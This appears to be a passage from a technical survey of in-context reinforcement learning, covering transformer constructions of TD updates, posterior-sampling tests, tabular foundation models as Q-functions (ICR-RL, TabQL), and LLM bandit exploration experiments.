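The table grows with the square of the number of states, but not with experience. With 4 actions, 50 states need about 10,000 numbers and 500 states about a million. Zighem and Vie also expect a network trained on small MDPs to struggle with much larger ones, because the larger MDPs' graphs have a different structure. With continuous states, the agent almost never visits the same state twice, so the table would gain a new row at nearly every step and no longer summarise the agent's experience. Zighem and Vie propose describing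 each state by its features, so that the network could generalise from similar states, and replacing the list of action probabilities with a continuous distribution. They have not tested either change.

The table also fails when the agent can't observe the whole state. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent's coordinates don't show whether it has already found the key. The table would average visits with and without the key into one row, but a model given the full sequence can distinguish them.

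## What algorithm the forward pass carries out

Zighem and Vie designed their transformer's layers to carry rewards back step by step, but an ordinary transformer's layers need not work this way. A frozen transformer might still run an RL algorithm internally, or it might do something weaker, such as recognising a familiar task.

An algorithm is expressible if some setting of the weights makes the network run it, and learned if training reaches such a setting. Expressibility is much easier to prove. *Transformers as Decision Makers*, for example, constructs weights that make a transformer run Thompson sampling, but Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) object that there is no evidence that any training produces those weights. Their paper, *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studies both expressibility and learning.

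### One temporal-difference update per layer

Wang and colleagues study policy evaluation, which means estimating the return $v(s)$ that a fixed policy will collect from each state. The estimate is $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the state and $w$ is a list of weights. TD learning improves $w$ using the temporal-difference errors on $n$ observed transitions:

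$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, \phi(s_i), \qquad \delta_i = r_i + \gamma\, w\cdot\phi(s'_i) - w\cdot\phi(s_i)$$

The prompt is a matrix with one column per transition and a last column for the query state $s_q$, whose value the network has to estimate:

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} \phi(s_1) & \cdots & \phi(s_n) & \phi(s_q) \\ \gamma\phi(s'_1) & \cdots & \gamma\phi(s'_n) & 0 \\ r_1 & \cdots & r_n & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

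The network uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions. Each layer computes

$$Z \leftarrow Z + \frac{1}{n}\, W_v Z M \big(Z^\top W_s Z\big), \qquad W_s = \alpha\begin{bmatrix} -I & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The fixed matrix $M$ stops the query column from influencing the others. $W_v$ is zero except for a 1 in its bottom-right corner, so the layer changes only the bottom row of $Z$. That row starts as the rewards, which are also the TD errors when $w = 0$. After each layer, it holds the TD errors for the updated $w$, so the network runs TD without storing $w$ explicitly. The row's last entry after each layer is minus the estimated value of the query state.

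Take the last two forward moves in the corridor, from $s_2$ to $s_3$ with reward 0 and from $s_3$ to the goal with reward 1. Each state has its own feature, the goal's features are zero, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 1$, and the query is $s_2$:

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

In the first layer, only the second column has a nonzero bottom entry. Its scores with the three columns are 0.9, −1 and 0. The layer multiplies these scores by that entry and by $1/n = 1/2$, then adds the results, 0.45, −0.5 and 0, to the bottom row.

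| Layers completed | Bottom row | Value of s2 | Value of s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.45, 0.25, −0.225) | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.338, 0.125, −0.45) | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The true values are 0.9 and 1. The reward reaches $s_3$ in the first layer and $s_2$ in the second, so when every state has its own feature, a three-layer network can't use a reward more than three moves away.

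### What training finds

To test whether training finds these weights, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem. The layers shared their weights, and training could change every entry. The loss only encouraged accurate value estimates. The learned matrices, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched the construction up to scale.

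The same architecture can also implement the residual-gradient method, a less successful relative of TD, but training did not produce it. TD also did not emerge when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task. Like OmniRL, the network learned a general method only after training on varied tasks.

The accompanying theorem is much weaker than the experiment. It covers the average update of a one-layer network and proves that once the weights have a certain form, they keep it, but not that training reaches that form. A one-layer network that starts from $w = 0$ also has TD errors equal to the rewards, so the next state doesn't affect them. The theorem therefore leaves out bootstrapping, which distinguishes TD from simpler methods.

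*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in deeper networks, the TD weights are a global minimiser of the training loss, and that their value estimates become exact as the number of layers grows. However, the prompt in this proof lists every state once, along with its true transition probabilities, which an agent normally doesn't know. Other weights might also minimise the loss, and training might not reach a global minimum.

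### Softmax attention

Practical transformers use softmax attention. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, construct weights that make such a transformer run a variant of TD:

$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \sum_{k} K(s_k, s)\, \delta_k$$

The share $K(s_k,s)$ is larger when the features of $s_k$ and $s$ are more similar, and the shares for each $s$ add up to one. kNN-TD also spreads its corrections according to similarity. Each layer needs two attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel), one to update the current state's value and one to update the next state's.

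The convergence proof assumes that each state puts more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of its weight on visits to that same state. With a discount of 0.9, this is over 95%, so the guarantee covers only networks that work almost like a table. The guaranteed reduction in error is less than 5% per layer, so 15 layers are guaranteed to remove only about half of the initial error. More layers can't remove the error caused by a short context.

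Training on Boyan's chain produced weights that resembled the construction, but the evidence is weaker than for linear attention. Xie and colleagues fixed some weights so that no layer could overwrite the features or rewards, and they show the matrices from the point in training when the match was closest.

### From evaluating a policy to improving it

An agent also has to choose actions. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that one linear-attention layer can perform a SARSA update. SARSA learns Q-values from the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent took next. The prompt contains the current weights $w$, and the layer outputs new ones. A separate program then uses the new weights to choose actions, collects 20 more transitions and calls the layer again. ICR-RL also relies on an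 explicit loop outside the network.

The layer can also update a policy and a value function together, but only if the prompt contains the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities. When Liang and Lai supplied raw features instead, the trained transformer no longer recovered the exact policy update.

Liang and Lai trained the network to reproduce the result of each SARSA update, whereas the network in Wang and colleagues' experiment had to learn TD without being shown its updates. Liang and Lai prove that their training converges if the weights start close enough to a solution and the tasks are varied enough. In practice, it also worked when the relevant parts of the matrices started at small random values and the rest were set to zero. After training on 5,000 random MDPs with 9 states and 4 actions, the network closely tracked SARSA on 100 new ones and approached the best possible returns.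 A version with a single softmax head did worse.

SARSA evaluates the policy that collected the data, whereas Q-learning can learn about a better one. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) expresses a softened form of Q-learning in two layers. The first uses softmax attention to average the values of the possible next actions, giving action $a$ a weight proportional to $e^{Q(s',a)/\tau}$. The second performs the update. With a temperature $\tau$ of 0.2 and two actions worth 0 and 1, the average is 0.993, almost the maximum. With actions worth 0 and 0.1, it is 0.062, well below the maximum of 0.1.

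Mo and colleagues also trained their network to copy the correct update. It copied the update closely and chose the same greedy action as Q-learning nearly 100% of the time. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the average closer to the maximum, but the worst-case number of training steps grows as $1/\tau^5$, so halving $\tau$ multiplies it by 32. This result holds only near a solution and for a reduced set of weights. The prompt must also list every possible next action, and a hand-designed mask selects which of them to compare for each transition.

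### Chain of thought as extra iterations

A network that makes one update per layer can make only as many updates as it has layers. In a chain of thought, a model generates intermediate results and adds them to its context before answering. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) shows how this lets a single linear-attention layer perform any number of TD updates. Each generated token contains the next version of $w$ instead of words. In the corridor example, three generated tokens would give the same values as three layers.

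The error falls geometrically with the number of generated steps until it reaches a floor set by the amount of data. For a squared error measure, this floor is proportional to $d/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of transitions halves it. Further computation on the same context can't lower it. The proof assumes linear attention, a fixed policy, and a chain of states that keeps returning to every state.

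In the experiment, the network trained on 5,000 versions of Boyan's chain and generated 16 steps for each update of its weights. All the weights could change, and their average over 10 runs closely resembled the construction. The proof about training is again narrower, because it fixes most of the weights in advance, uses data from a single task, and shows only that the TD weights minimise the loss as the number of generated steps grows.

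### Does in-context RL sample from a posterior?

DPT predicts the best action from a context. In theory, with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive network, it should perform posterior sampling, a generalisation of Thompson sampling. It would draw a whole task according to its probability given the evidence, then take the best action for that task.

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (October 2026), Chen, Du and colleagues tested whether trained models behave this way. They used bandits with normally distributed rewards, bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, and linear bandits, in which the levers' average rewards depend on shared unknown parameters. Besides DPT, they tested two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in the record of an expert algorithm such as Thompson sampling.

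The first test checks whether the models ignore irrelevant details. If rewards are normally distributed with a known variance, only the number of pulls and the total reward of each lever matter. Two pulls of a lever that pay 0 and 2, in either order, are the same evidence as two that pay 1 each. Chen and colleagues sorted contexts by reward, or replaced each lever's rewards with its average plus balanced noise, and compared the action probabilities before and after. They repeated this for 5,000 bandits at each context length. All three models failed every test.

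The second test checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent with its own predictions. In the earlier bandit, lever A always pays 0.6 and lever B always pays either 1 or 0, with equal chances. A posterior sampler pulls B with probability 0.5. After one simulated pull and its result, that probability may become 0, 0.5 or 1, but its average across simulations must still be 0.5. Chen and colleagues had DPT′ and GDPT generate 5,000 continuations from each starting context. DPT′ failed the test in every setting, and GDPT failed in all but two.

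DPT′ should fail this test even with perfect training. It learns the reward of the best action, so whenever it simulates pulling B, it also simulates a reward of 1. The average probability of pulling B then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. GDPT learns from the rewards of the actions taken, so its failures are more informative.

Chen and colleagues also removed DPT's sensitivity to the order of its context. The modified model passed the sorting test automatically, but still failed when they replaced the rewards. They conclude that these models may not be posterior samplers in practice. Many p-values are below $10^{-300}$, which is overwhelming evidence of some deviation. But p-values don't measure the size of the deviation, and 5,000 samples can reveal small differences. Sorted contexts also differ from those in training, so a network could fail on them and still be nearly Bayesian on ordinary contexts.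 GDPT lost about as little reward as Thompson sampling on bandits with normally distributed rewards, so good decisions are not evidence of posterior sampling.

### Evidence from larger and less constrained models

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, provide the most direct evidence about a large model. They gave Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text, three simple RL tasks. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler components, they found components that closely matched TD errors. Interventions on these components confirmed that they help the model compute TD errors and Q-values.

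This evidence makes it credible that a large model can use something like TD without RL training. It doesn't establish that the model performs one update per layer, or that it uses the same mechanism in harder tasks. Kwon and colleagues' language models improved almost as much with false rewards as with true ones, which should not happen if a model relies on TD.

Training can also produce an unfamiliar algorithm. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer to learn in context on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. The transformer stored intermediate results in the tokens of its context and retrieved them at decision time. This strategy matched neither standard model-free RL, which learns values directly from experience, nor standard planning with a model of the environment.

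The constructions are therefore a reason to look for TD in a large model, but they do not show that it is there. They also give the network a convenient input, with each state, its discounted successor and the reward already in one column. A language model has to gather these from separate words, and its weights were not trained on thousands of small MDPs. The convergence guarantees apply only to the constructed weights, so a large model's reliability on a new task still has to be measured.

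## Regression transformers as Q-functions: ICR-RL and TabQL

If an ordinary program computes the Bellman targets, a frozen transformer only has to do regression and doesn't need to run an RL algorithm in its layers. Given some states and actions with their Q-values, it predicts the Q-values of others. ICR-RL, by Schiff, Lindenbaum and Efroni, works this way. Its regression model, TabPFN, was trained on synthetic tables and never on a decision problem. TabQL, published in May 2026, uses the same kind of model but gets its Q-values from a DQN.

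### How TabPFN predicts from a table

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network (PFN), a transformer trained to fill in missing labels in randomly generated datasets. The program that generates the datasets is called the prior. The first TabPFN could only classify rows. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented a second version that can also predict numbers.

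One step of pre-training works roughly as follows:

1. The program draws a random causal model, in which each column of a table is a function of a few other columns plus noise.
2. It generates a table from this model, picks one column as the label and hides the label in some of the rows.
3. The transformer receives all the rows. Attention lets each row with a hidden label, called a query, draw on the labelled rows.
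4. The transformer outputs a probability distribution for each hidden label, and a gradient step makes the true labels more probable.

With $\mathcal{D}$ for the labelled rows and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{query}}$ for the others, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{query}}} \log q_\theta(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

For numerical labels, the transformer gives a probability to each of many small ranges, and the prediction is their weighted average.

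Let $\xi$ stand for the hidden model that generated a table. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) explains that a PFN trained in this way approximates the posterior predictive distribution,

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \xi)\; p(\xi \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\xi$$

The ideal network averages the predictions of all the models in the prior, weighting each by its probability given the labelled rows. Suppose the prior contains only two models, $y = x$ and $y = x^2$, with equal probability. A labelled row with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$ fits both, so for a query at $x = 2$ the network gives half its probability to 2 and half to 4, and predicts their mean, 3. After another row with $x = 3$ and $y = 9$, only $y = x^2$ remains, and the prediction becomes 4 without any change to the network's weights.

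The developers train the network only once for a given prior. A user then puts labelled rows in the context and gets predictions from a forward pass. According to Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the second version accepts up to 10,000 rows and has 11 million parameters for regression. ICR-RL uses this version. The newest release, TabPFN-3.5, accepts a million rows and has 220 million parameters.

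### The ICR-RL loop

ICR-RL turns the agent's experience into such a table. Each row holds a state and an action, and the label is an estimated Q-value. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Play the first episode with random actions and put its transitions in the context.
2. Label every stored pair $(s_i, a_i)$ with its reward $r_i$. Then, for several rounds, have TabPFN predict the Q-value of every action in every next state $s'_i$, and replace each label with the Bellman target $r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_i, a')$.
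3. Play an episode. In each state, query TabPFN with one row per action and take the action with the highest prediction, or a random action with probability $\varepsilon$.
4. If the episode's return is above the 95th percentile of earlier returns, add its transitions to the context and go back to step 2. Otherwise leave it out and go back to step 3.

Step 2 is fitted Q-iteration, and only the labels change from round to round. Suppose a stored transition has a reward of 1.5 and leads to a state where the agent then pushed left and received 1.2. After the initial labelling, TabPFN should predict about 1.2 for pushing left there, because that row is in the context. The agent has never pushed right in that state, so TabPFN has to predict its value from similar rows. If it predicts 1.4, the first transition's new label is $1.5 + 0.99 \times 1.4 = 2.886$. This label depends on a guess about an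 action the agent hasn't tried in that state, and it remains a guess until the agent tries the action there in an episode good enough to enter the context.

The percentile rule keeps the context small and full of successful behaviour. When Schiff and colleagues varied the threshold on MountainCar between the 40th and 95th percentiles, the 90th and 95th gave the best results, which were nearly identical. The rule would be risky in a task with random outcomes. Even if an agent never improved, about one episode in twenty would still be above the threshold, and in a game of chance those would be the lucky ones. TabPFN would then overvalue gambles, as MFEC does when it stores the highest return. The three test tasks don't expose this weakness, because an action in a given state always has the same result.

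### Results on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot

Schiff and colleagues ran ICR-RL for 250 episodes with 10 random seeds on each of three standard control tasks. All the methods learned from the same shaped rewards, which give the agent feedback at every step. ICR-RL learned about as well as DQN and better than PPO. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they write that it "matches or outperforms state-of-the-art methods", naming DQN and PPO.

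They also replaced TabPFN with two other tabular foundation models, TabICL, which was built for larger tables, and TabFlex, which uses linear attention to reduce computation. TabICL did better than TabPFN on one of the three tasks, so the method doesn't depend on something peculiar to TabPFN, and better regression models may improve it without changes to the loop.

The comparison with PPO is weaker than the abstract suggests, because PPO had at most 24 rounds of updates on MountainCar. Each round contained 320 gradient steps, but the agent could change its behaviour only between rounds. PPO is at a greater disadvantage on CartPole because failed episodes end early. A random policy drops the pole after about 20 steps, so PPO would need about 100 of its 250 episodes to collect the 2,048 steps required for its first update.

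TRPO, the third baseline, updated every 512 steps, which allowed up to 97 updates on MountainCar and a first update on CartPole after about 25 episodes. This makes it a somewhat fairer example of a policy-gradient method. DQN is the most informative baseline because it took a gradient step after every environment step, up to 50,000 on MountainCar. Matching DQN over so few episodes without gradient steps is impressive for a model that was never trained on RL.

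ICR-RL also benefited somewhat from its settings. Its exploration schedule was different on Acrobot than on the other two tasks, while DQN's exploration rate always started at 0.95. In separate tests on MountainCar, a starting rate of 0.7 and a decay factor of 0.99 per episode worked best, and the main MountainCar comparison uses these values. Schiff and colleagues list a single set of hyperparameters for each baseline. Adkins and colleagues found that PPO's best settings differ a lot even between similar robots, so tuning the baselines for each task could have changed the ranking.

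The exploration schedule also affects the learning curves. On Acrobot, the exploration rate after 250 episodes is still $0.95 \times 0.9955^{250}$, or about 0.31, so nearly a third of the agent's actions were random when the experiment ended. Its learned policy may therefore have been better than its returns suggest.

Schiff and colleagues list "continuous state-action support" among ICR-RL's advantages, but their experiments support only the claim about continuous states. CartPole has two actions and the other tasks have three, and the agent queries every one. For a robot arm with seven joints and 11 torque levels per joint, the same procedure would need 19.5 million query rows at every step. An agent could instead query a random sample of actions, which might miss the best one, or follow the gradient of the predicted Q-value with respect to the action, which would reintroduce backpropagation.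 The published tests include neither approach.

### The mismatch with TabPFN's training data

TabPFN's synthetic tables have independent rows, all drawn from the same distribution. Schiff and colleagues point out that in ICR-RL's tables, consecutive transitions are correlated because each state follows from the one before, the labels contain TabPFN's own earlier predictions, and the distribution of states shifts as the policy improves. They call it surprising that the method works at all.

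A later experiment suggests that correlated rows are a minor problem. In *An Evaluation of Tabular Foundation Models as Training-Free World Models*, Lee, Takase and Farahat (2026) used the same version of TabPFN to predict how a system's state changes from one step to the next. The context held up to 500 consecutive transitions, so its rows were strongly correlated. Across five systems, including two simulated robots, TabPFN was more accurate than neural networks trained from scratch on the same data whenever the context held at least 10 transitions.

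TabPFN did worse when it had to predict from its own earlier predictions. Lee and colleagues had it predict 20 steps ahead, adding each predicted state to the context and dropping the oldest row. The table shows the squared error after 20 steps for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Method | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Assuming that nothing changes | 1.9 |
| TabPFN, 20 rows of context | 4.5 |
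| TabPFN, 100 rows | 0.29 |
| TabPFN, 500 rows | 0.25 |
| Recurrent network trained on about 800,000 transitions | 0.75 |

TabPFN's error is large with a context of 20 rows, probably because its own predictions soon make up most of the context. A context of 500 rows still consists mostly of real data. The trained network did far better than TabPFN on Hopper, another simulated robot, although that result comes from a single test episode.

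ICR-RL can't dilute its predictions with real data in the same way. From the first round of relabelling, nearly every label combines an observed reward with a prediction, however many transitions the context holds. The self-generated labels are therefore a bigger concern than the correlation between rows.

The labels in the three test tasks contain little noise, however, because the state and action completely determine the reward and the next state. Schiff and colleagues argue that the label noise is neither independent nor identically distributed, but once the previous round's estimate is fixed, each label is an exact function of its row, apart from random noise of at most 0.0001 that they add to each reward to avoid a division by zero. TabPFN therefore has to interpolate a smooth function from nearly clean examples, which it was trained to do. Random transitions would make the labels noisy,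 which would be a harder test of the mismatch.

Distribution shift also affects TabPFN differently than DQN. TabPFN carries nothing over from earlier contexts, so it can't be stuck with weights that suited an old policy. But its queries differ from the labelled rows in its context. Computing a target requires a value estimate for every action, while the context mostly contains the actions of successful episodes. With three actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, the agent departs from its preferred action in only about 7% of steps. The maximum in the Bellman target then favours whichever untried action TabPFN overestimates.

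Newer models may cope better with such data. Prior Labs acknowledge that earlier tabular foundation models fell behind tuned conventional models when the test rows came from a later time or a different group than the labelled rows. They adjusted the prior of TabPFN-3.5 towards grouped data, and the model matches the best conventional models in both situations on tables of up to 100,000 rows. This adjustment doesn't address labels that contain the model's own predictions. To handle those labels, Schiff and colleagues propose adding Bellman targets from synthetic Markov chains to the pre-training data.

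### Ten iterations instead of a hundred

Schiff and colleagues set the number of FQI rounds to $K = \alpha/(1-\gamma)$ and expected to need $\alpha$ near 1, since theory suggests about 100 rounds at a discount of 0.99. On MountainCar, however, ICR-RL did best with $\alpha = 0.1$, or 10 rounds. Errors in the self-generated labels may help to explain why fewer rounds worked better.

Ten rounds let the agent look only about ten steps ahead. If the estimates start from zero, each round adds one more future reward, and $K$ rounds cover a share $1-\gamma^K$ of the total discounted weight, which is 9.6% for 10 rounds and 63% for 100. The short horizon may be enough on MountainCar because the shaped reward gives credit for speed and progress at every step. An action that builds up speed therefore brings more reward within a few steps, long before the car reaches the flag.

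More rounds also accumulate more error. If every round adds a regression error of at most $e$, the total can reach

$$e + \gamma e + \dots + \gamma^{K-1} e = e\,\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}$$

This is $9.6e$ after 10 rounds and $63e$ after 100. The upward bias from the maximum builds up in the same way. But the formula alone can't explain why 10 rounds should be best. The error from stopping early is at most $\gamma^K r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. Adding the two gives

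$$\frac{e}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K\,\frac{r_{\max} - e}{1-\gamma}$$

which keeps falling as $K$ grows unless $e$ is larger than $r_{\max}$. So either TabPFN's worst errors on untried actions are as large as the rewards themselves, or its errors grow from round to round as the labels spread out. The bound describes the worst case, and a small average error could still hide a few actions with badly wrong values.

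Repeating the experiment with a reward only at the goal would help separate these explanations. If the short horizon works because of the shaping, it should fail in this version, since a state more than ten steps from the goal would have a value of zero. TabPFN-RL, the first version of the method, used 60 rounds on all three tasks and still kept up with DQN, so ten is probably not a general optimum. The number of rounds is a hyperparameter that needs tuning.

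### TabQL: a DQN supplies the labels

TabQL avoids repeated relabelling by having another learner estimate the Q-values. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues has two phases:

1. For a warm-up period of $T_0$ steps, train an ordinary DQN. For each state it visits, store its current Q-value estimate for every action.
2. After the warm-up, put the most recent stored states in the context of a frozen tabular model, with the DQN's estimates as labels. The tabular model predicts the Q-value of each action in the current state, and the agent usually takes the best one. The DQN keeps training by gradient descent after every step and labels the new states.

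TabQL is a hybrid, because gradient descent produces all the values that the tabular model learns from. In their comparison of methods, Liu and colleagues list TabQL as having no parameter updates during RL, which is true of the tabular model but not of the DQN.

TabQL calls its second phase "in-context Bellman inference", which is also misleading. The tabular model receives states, actions and the DQN's Q-values, but no rewards or next states. It can smooth the DQN's estimates and extend them to nearby states, but it can't compute a Bellman target. In ICR-RL, by contrast, every label includes the reward, and TabPFN's predictions supply the rest of it.

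#### What the error bound guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the largest error in TabQL's Q-values. The effect of the initial error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. In the long run, the bound depends on the tabular model's regression error, the error in the DQN's labels, and a sampling error that falls as the context contains more visits to each state. It divides the sum of the first two by $1-\gamma$. The sampling term grows even faster with the horizon.

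Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount is 0.99, and the DQN's labels are wrong by at most 0.1. A tabular model that copied the labels perfectly would also be wrong by at most 0.1, but the bound allows an error of 10. The corresponding bound on lost return is 1,980, although no policy can have a return above 100. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for long-horizon tasks, even when the labels are accurate.

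The proof's assumptions are also hard to accept. It assumes that the tabular model's predictions are already close to the true Q-values with high probability, which is nearly the conclusion. It also assumes that each prediction is close to a Bellman update of the model's previous predictions, though the model lacks the rewards needed to compute one. Finally, it treats the label error as fixed after the warm-up, while the algorithm keeps training the DQN. Liu and colleagues note that TabQL's predicted advantage over DQN vanishes if exploration is uniform, and that its performance falls back towards the DQN's in large state spaces.

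#### Results and the warm-up threshold

The experiments cover three small grid worlds (Taxi, CliffWalking and FrozenLake) and CartPole, with five seeds each. In Taxi, the agent has to pick up a passenger and drive to the right destination. Wang and colleagues also tested OmniRL on CliffWalking and FrozenLake. The table gives the settings that Liu and colleagues list for TabQL.

| Task | Warm-up steps | Context size |
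|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| FrozenLake | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Taxi | 25,000 | 1,000 |
| CartPole | 20,000 | 1,000 |

On the grid worlds, TabQL's returns jumped nearly to the optimum right after the switch, while DQN and two of its refinements needed about ten times as many steps. On CartPole, TabQL reached the maximum return of 500 much sooner than the three DQN methods. The results were similar with TabPFN and with TabDPT, another tabular foundation model. FQI on a fixed dataset eventually did about as well on Taxi and CliffWalking, but it had all its data from the start.

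TabQL still needs many steps, despite its large gain over DQN. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, tabular Q-learning needed only 3,100 steps on CliffWalking, less than a sixth of TabQL's warm-up. Those experiments used shaped rewards, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a plain table should do well on a small grid. For MountainCar, Liu and colleagues list a warm-up of 80,000 steps, while the whole ICR-RL experiment took at most 50,000, again with shaped rewards.

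It is also unclear why the tabular model chooses so much better actions than the DQN that supplies its labels. Liu and colleagues attribute this to TabPFN's prior, which favours simple functions and so smooths out the noise in the DQN's estimates. This is plausible, because a DQN can have roughly correct values and still wrongly rank two actions whose values are close. But the tabular model also received Taxi's state number in decoded form, and the time step within the episode as an extra input. Adding the time step improved its performance significantly. The paper doesn't establish that the DQN baselines had the same inputs. Fitting a simpler regression model to the same labels and inputs would show how much of the gain comes from pre-training.

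The warm-up has a sharp threshold. On Taxi, switching after 3,000 steps left TabQL with a poor policy, and it never recovered, while switching after 5,000 steps or more reliably led to optimal returns. On FrozenLake, switching after 50 or 100 steps failed, but any switch between 5,000 and 35,000 steps worked.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to bias in the early labels. The tabular model follows the wrong values, so the agent keeps visiting the same poor region, and the context fills with recent states from that region. The DQN continues to learn, but mostly from this narrow experience. More context can't help if its labels are biased in the same direction.

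Nobody knows the threshold for a new task in advance, and finding it by trial and error uses up the steps that TabQL is meant to save. Liu and colleagues describe an automatic rule based on the last 30 episodes, but as printed it can't work. For CartPole, it requires at least 20 of the 30 returns to exceed the median of those same 30, and at most 15 can. Their code presumably does something else. They also give the TabPFN version as 0.1.9, a first-generation release that could only do classification, not regression. Both details matter for reproducing the results.

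Liu and colleagues trained agents from many starting states and pooled their experience in one context. With this context, TabQL performed consistently from unseen starting states, while DQN often failed. In a related test on Taxi, they filled the context with the best trajectories of up to 50 fully trained agents, and performance on five new starting states improved as the number of trajectories grew. This usefully combines what several agents have learned, but gradient training had already solved the task from each of the earlier starting states.

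### Replications and later uses of tabular models

There is little independent evidence for ICR-RL. Liu and colleagues borrow its idea of filtering the context by quality for TabQL, but don't include ICR-RL among their five baselines. Lee and colleagues cite both methods but test TabPFN only as a predictor of states. The works below apply tabular models, or their training method, to related problems, but none repeats ICR-RL's experiments.

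Some researchers change the pre-training instead of reusing TabPFN. Zighem and Vie argue that RL can adopt the table format and synthetic training data without TabPFN itself, because an agent needs a policy rather than a missing label. Their graph network therefore outputs action probabilities. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) still predict values but train their network, InCOPE, on random MDPs. InCOPE takes data from one policy and estimates the expected return of another. They use dynamic programming to compute the exact answer for every training example.

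InCOPE removes the main mismatch in ICR-RL. Its training data consist of trajectories, and it produces a value in one forward pass, so its errors can't be reused as labels. Yu and colleagues tested it on navigation, tumour treatment, vehicle dispatch and a simulation of sepsis care built from patient data. It was more accurate than standard estimators when data were scarce and the policy being evaluated differed a lot from the one that collected the data. But it only handles small discrete problems, and it evaluates a given policy rather than searching for a better one.

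A tabular model could also improve exploration in ICR-RL. TabPFN outputs a distribution for each Q-value, but ICR-RL uses only the average and explores by acting at random. *PFN-TS* (2026) combines a tabular model with Thompson sampling in contextual bandits, where the agent observes some features before it chooses a lever. This lets the agent favour levers whose payoff is still uncertain. Extending this to ICR-RL would be harder, because TabPFN's distribution is computed as if the labels were correct and so doesn't include the errors in the Bellman targets.

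Tabular models are also used in gradient-based training of language models. *T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on household tasks and online shopping in text environments, where the only reward comes at the end. Each state from past successful attempts is labelled with the number of turns that remained, and a frozen TabPFN uses these examples to predict that number for the states of a new attempt. If a turn lowers the prediction from 6 to 4, it gets extra credit in the policy-gradient update. The labels are counts of real turns, so they contain none of TabPFN's predictions. With language models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this method achieved higher overall success than GRPO alone.

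## Language models that learn from reward in their context

In ICR-RL, a program turns rewards into Q-value labels before the frozen model receives them. With a language model, the program can be much simpler. It writes the task, the model's earlier attempts and their numerical rewards into the prompt as text. The model then generates another attempt, which the program scores and adds to the record. The weights stay fixed, and the model itself must infer what the rewards imply.

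### A bandit written as a prompt

Suppose a prompt describes two buttons, blue and green, that each give a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed, unknown probability. The model's task is to collect as much reward as it can in 20 presses. In the record so far, blue has given 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and green has given 0. The model has to name the next button to press.

The model first has to compute the averages, which are 0.6 for blue and 0 for green. A greedy agent would then press blue and might never try green again. But green's average rests on a single press. If all payoff probabilities were equally likely at the start, there is still a 21% chance that green is the better button, and Thompson sampling would press it with that probability. UCB1 adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t / n}$ to each average, where $t$ is the total number of presses and $n$ the number for that button. The scores are 1.45 for blue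 and 1.89 for green, so UCB1 presses green. The model should also consider how many presses remain. With 14 left, it could benefit from discovering that green is better, but with one left it couldn't.

### Exploration tests in 2024 and 2026

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 prompts of this kind. Their main bandit had five buttons, and each run lasted 100 presses. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent never pressed the best button in the second half, and how evenly the agent spread its presses. Evenness is five times the least-used button's share of the presses, so 1 means that all buttons were pressed equally often.

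| Agent | Best button abandoned | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint to explore, averages and reasoning | 0% | 0.33 |

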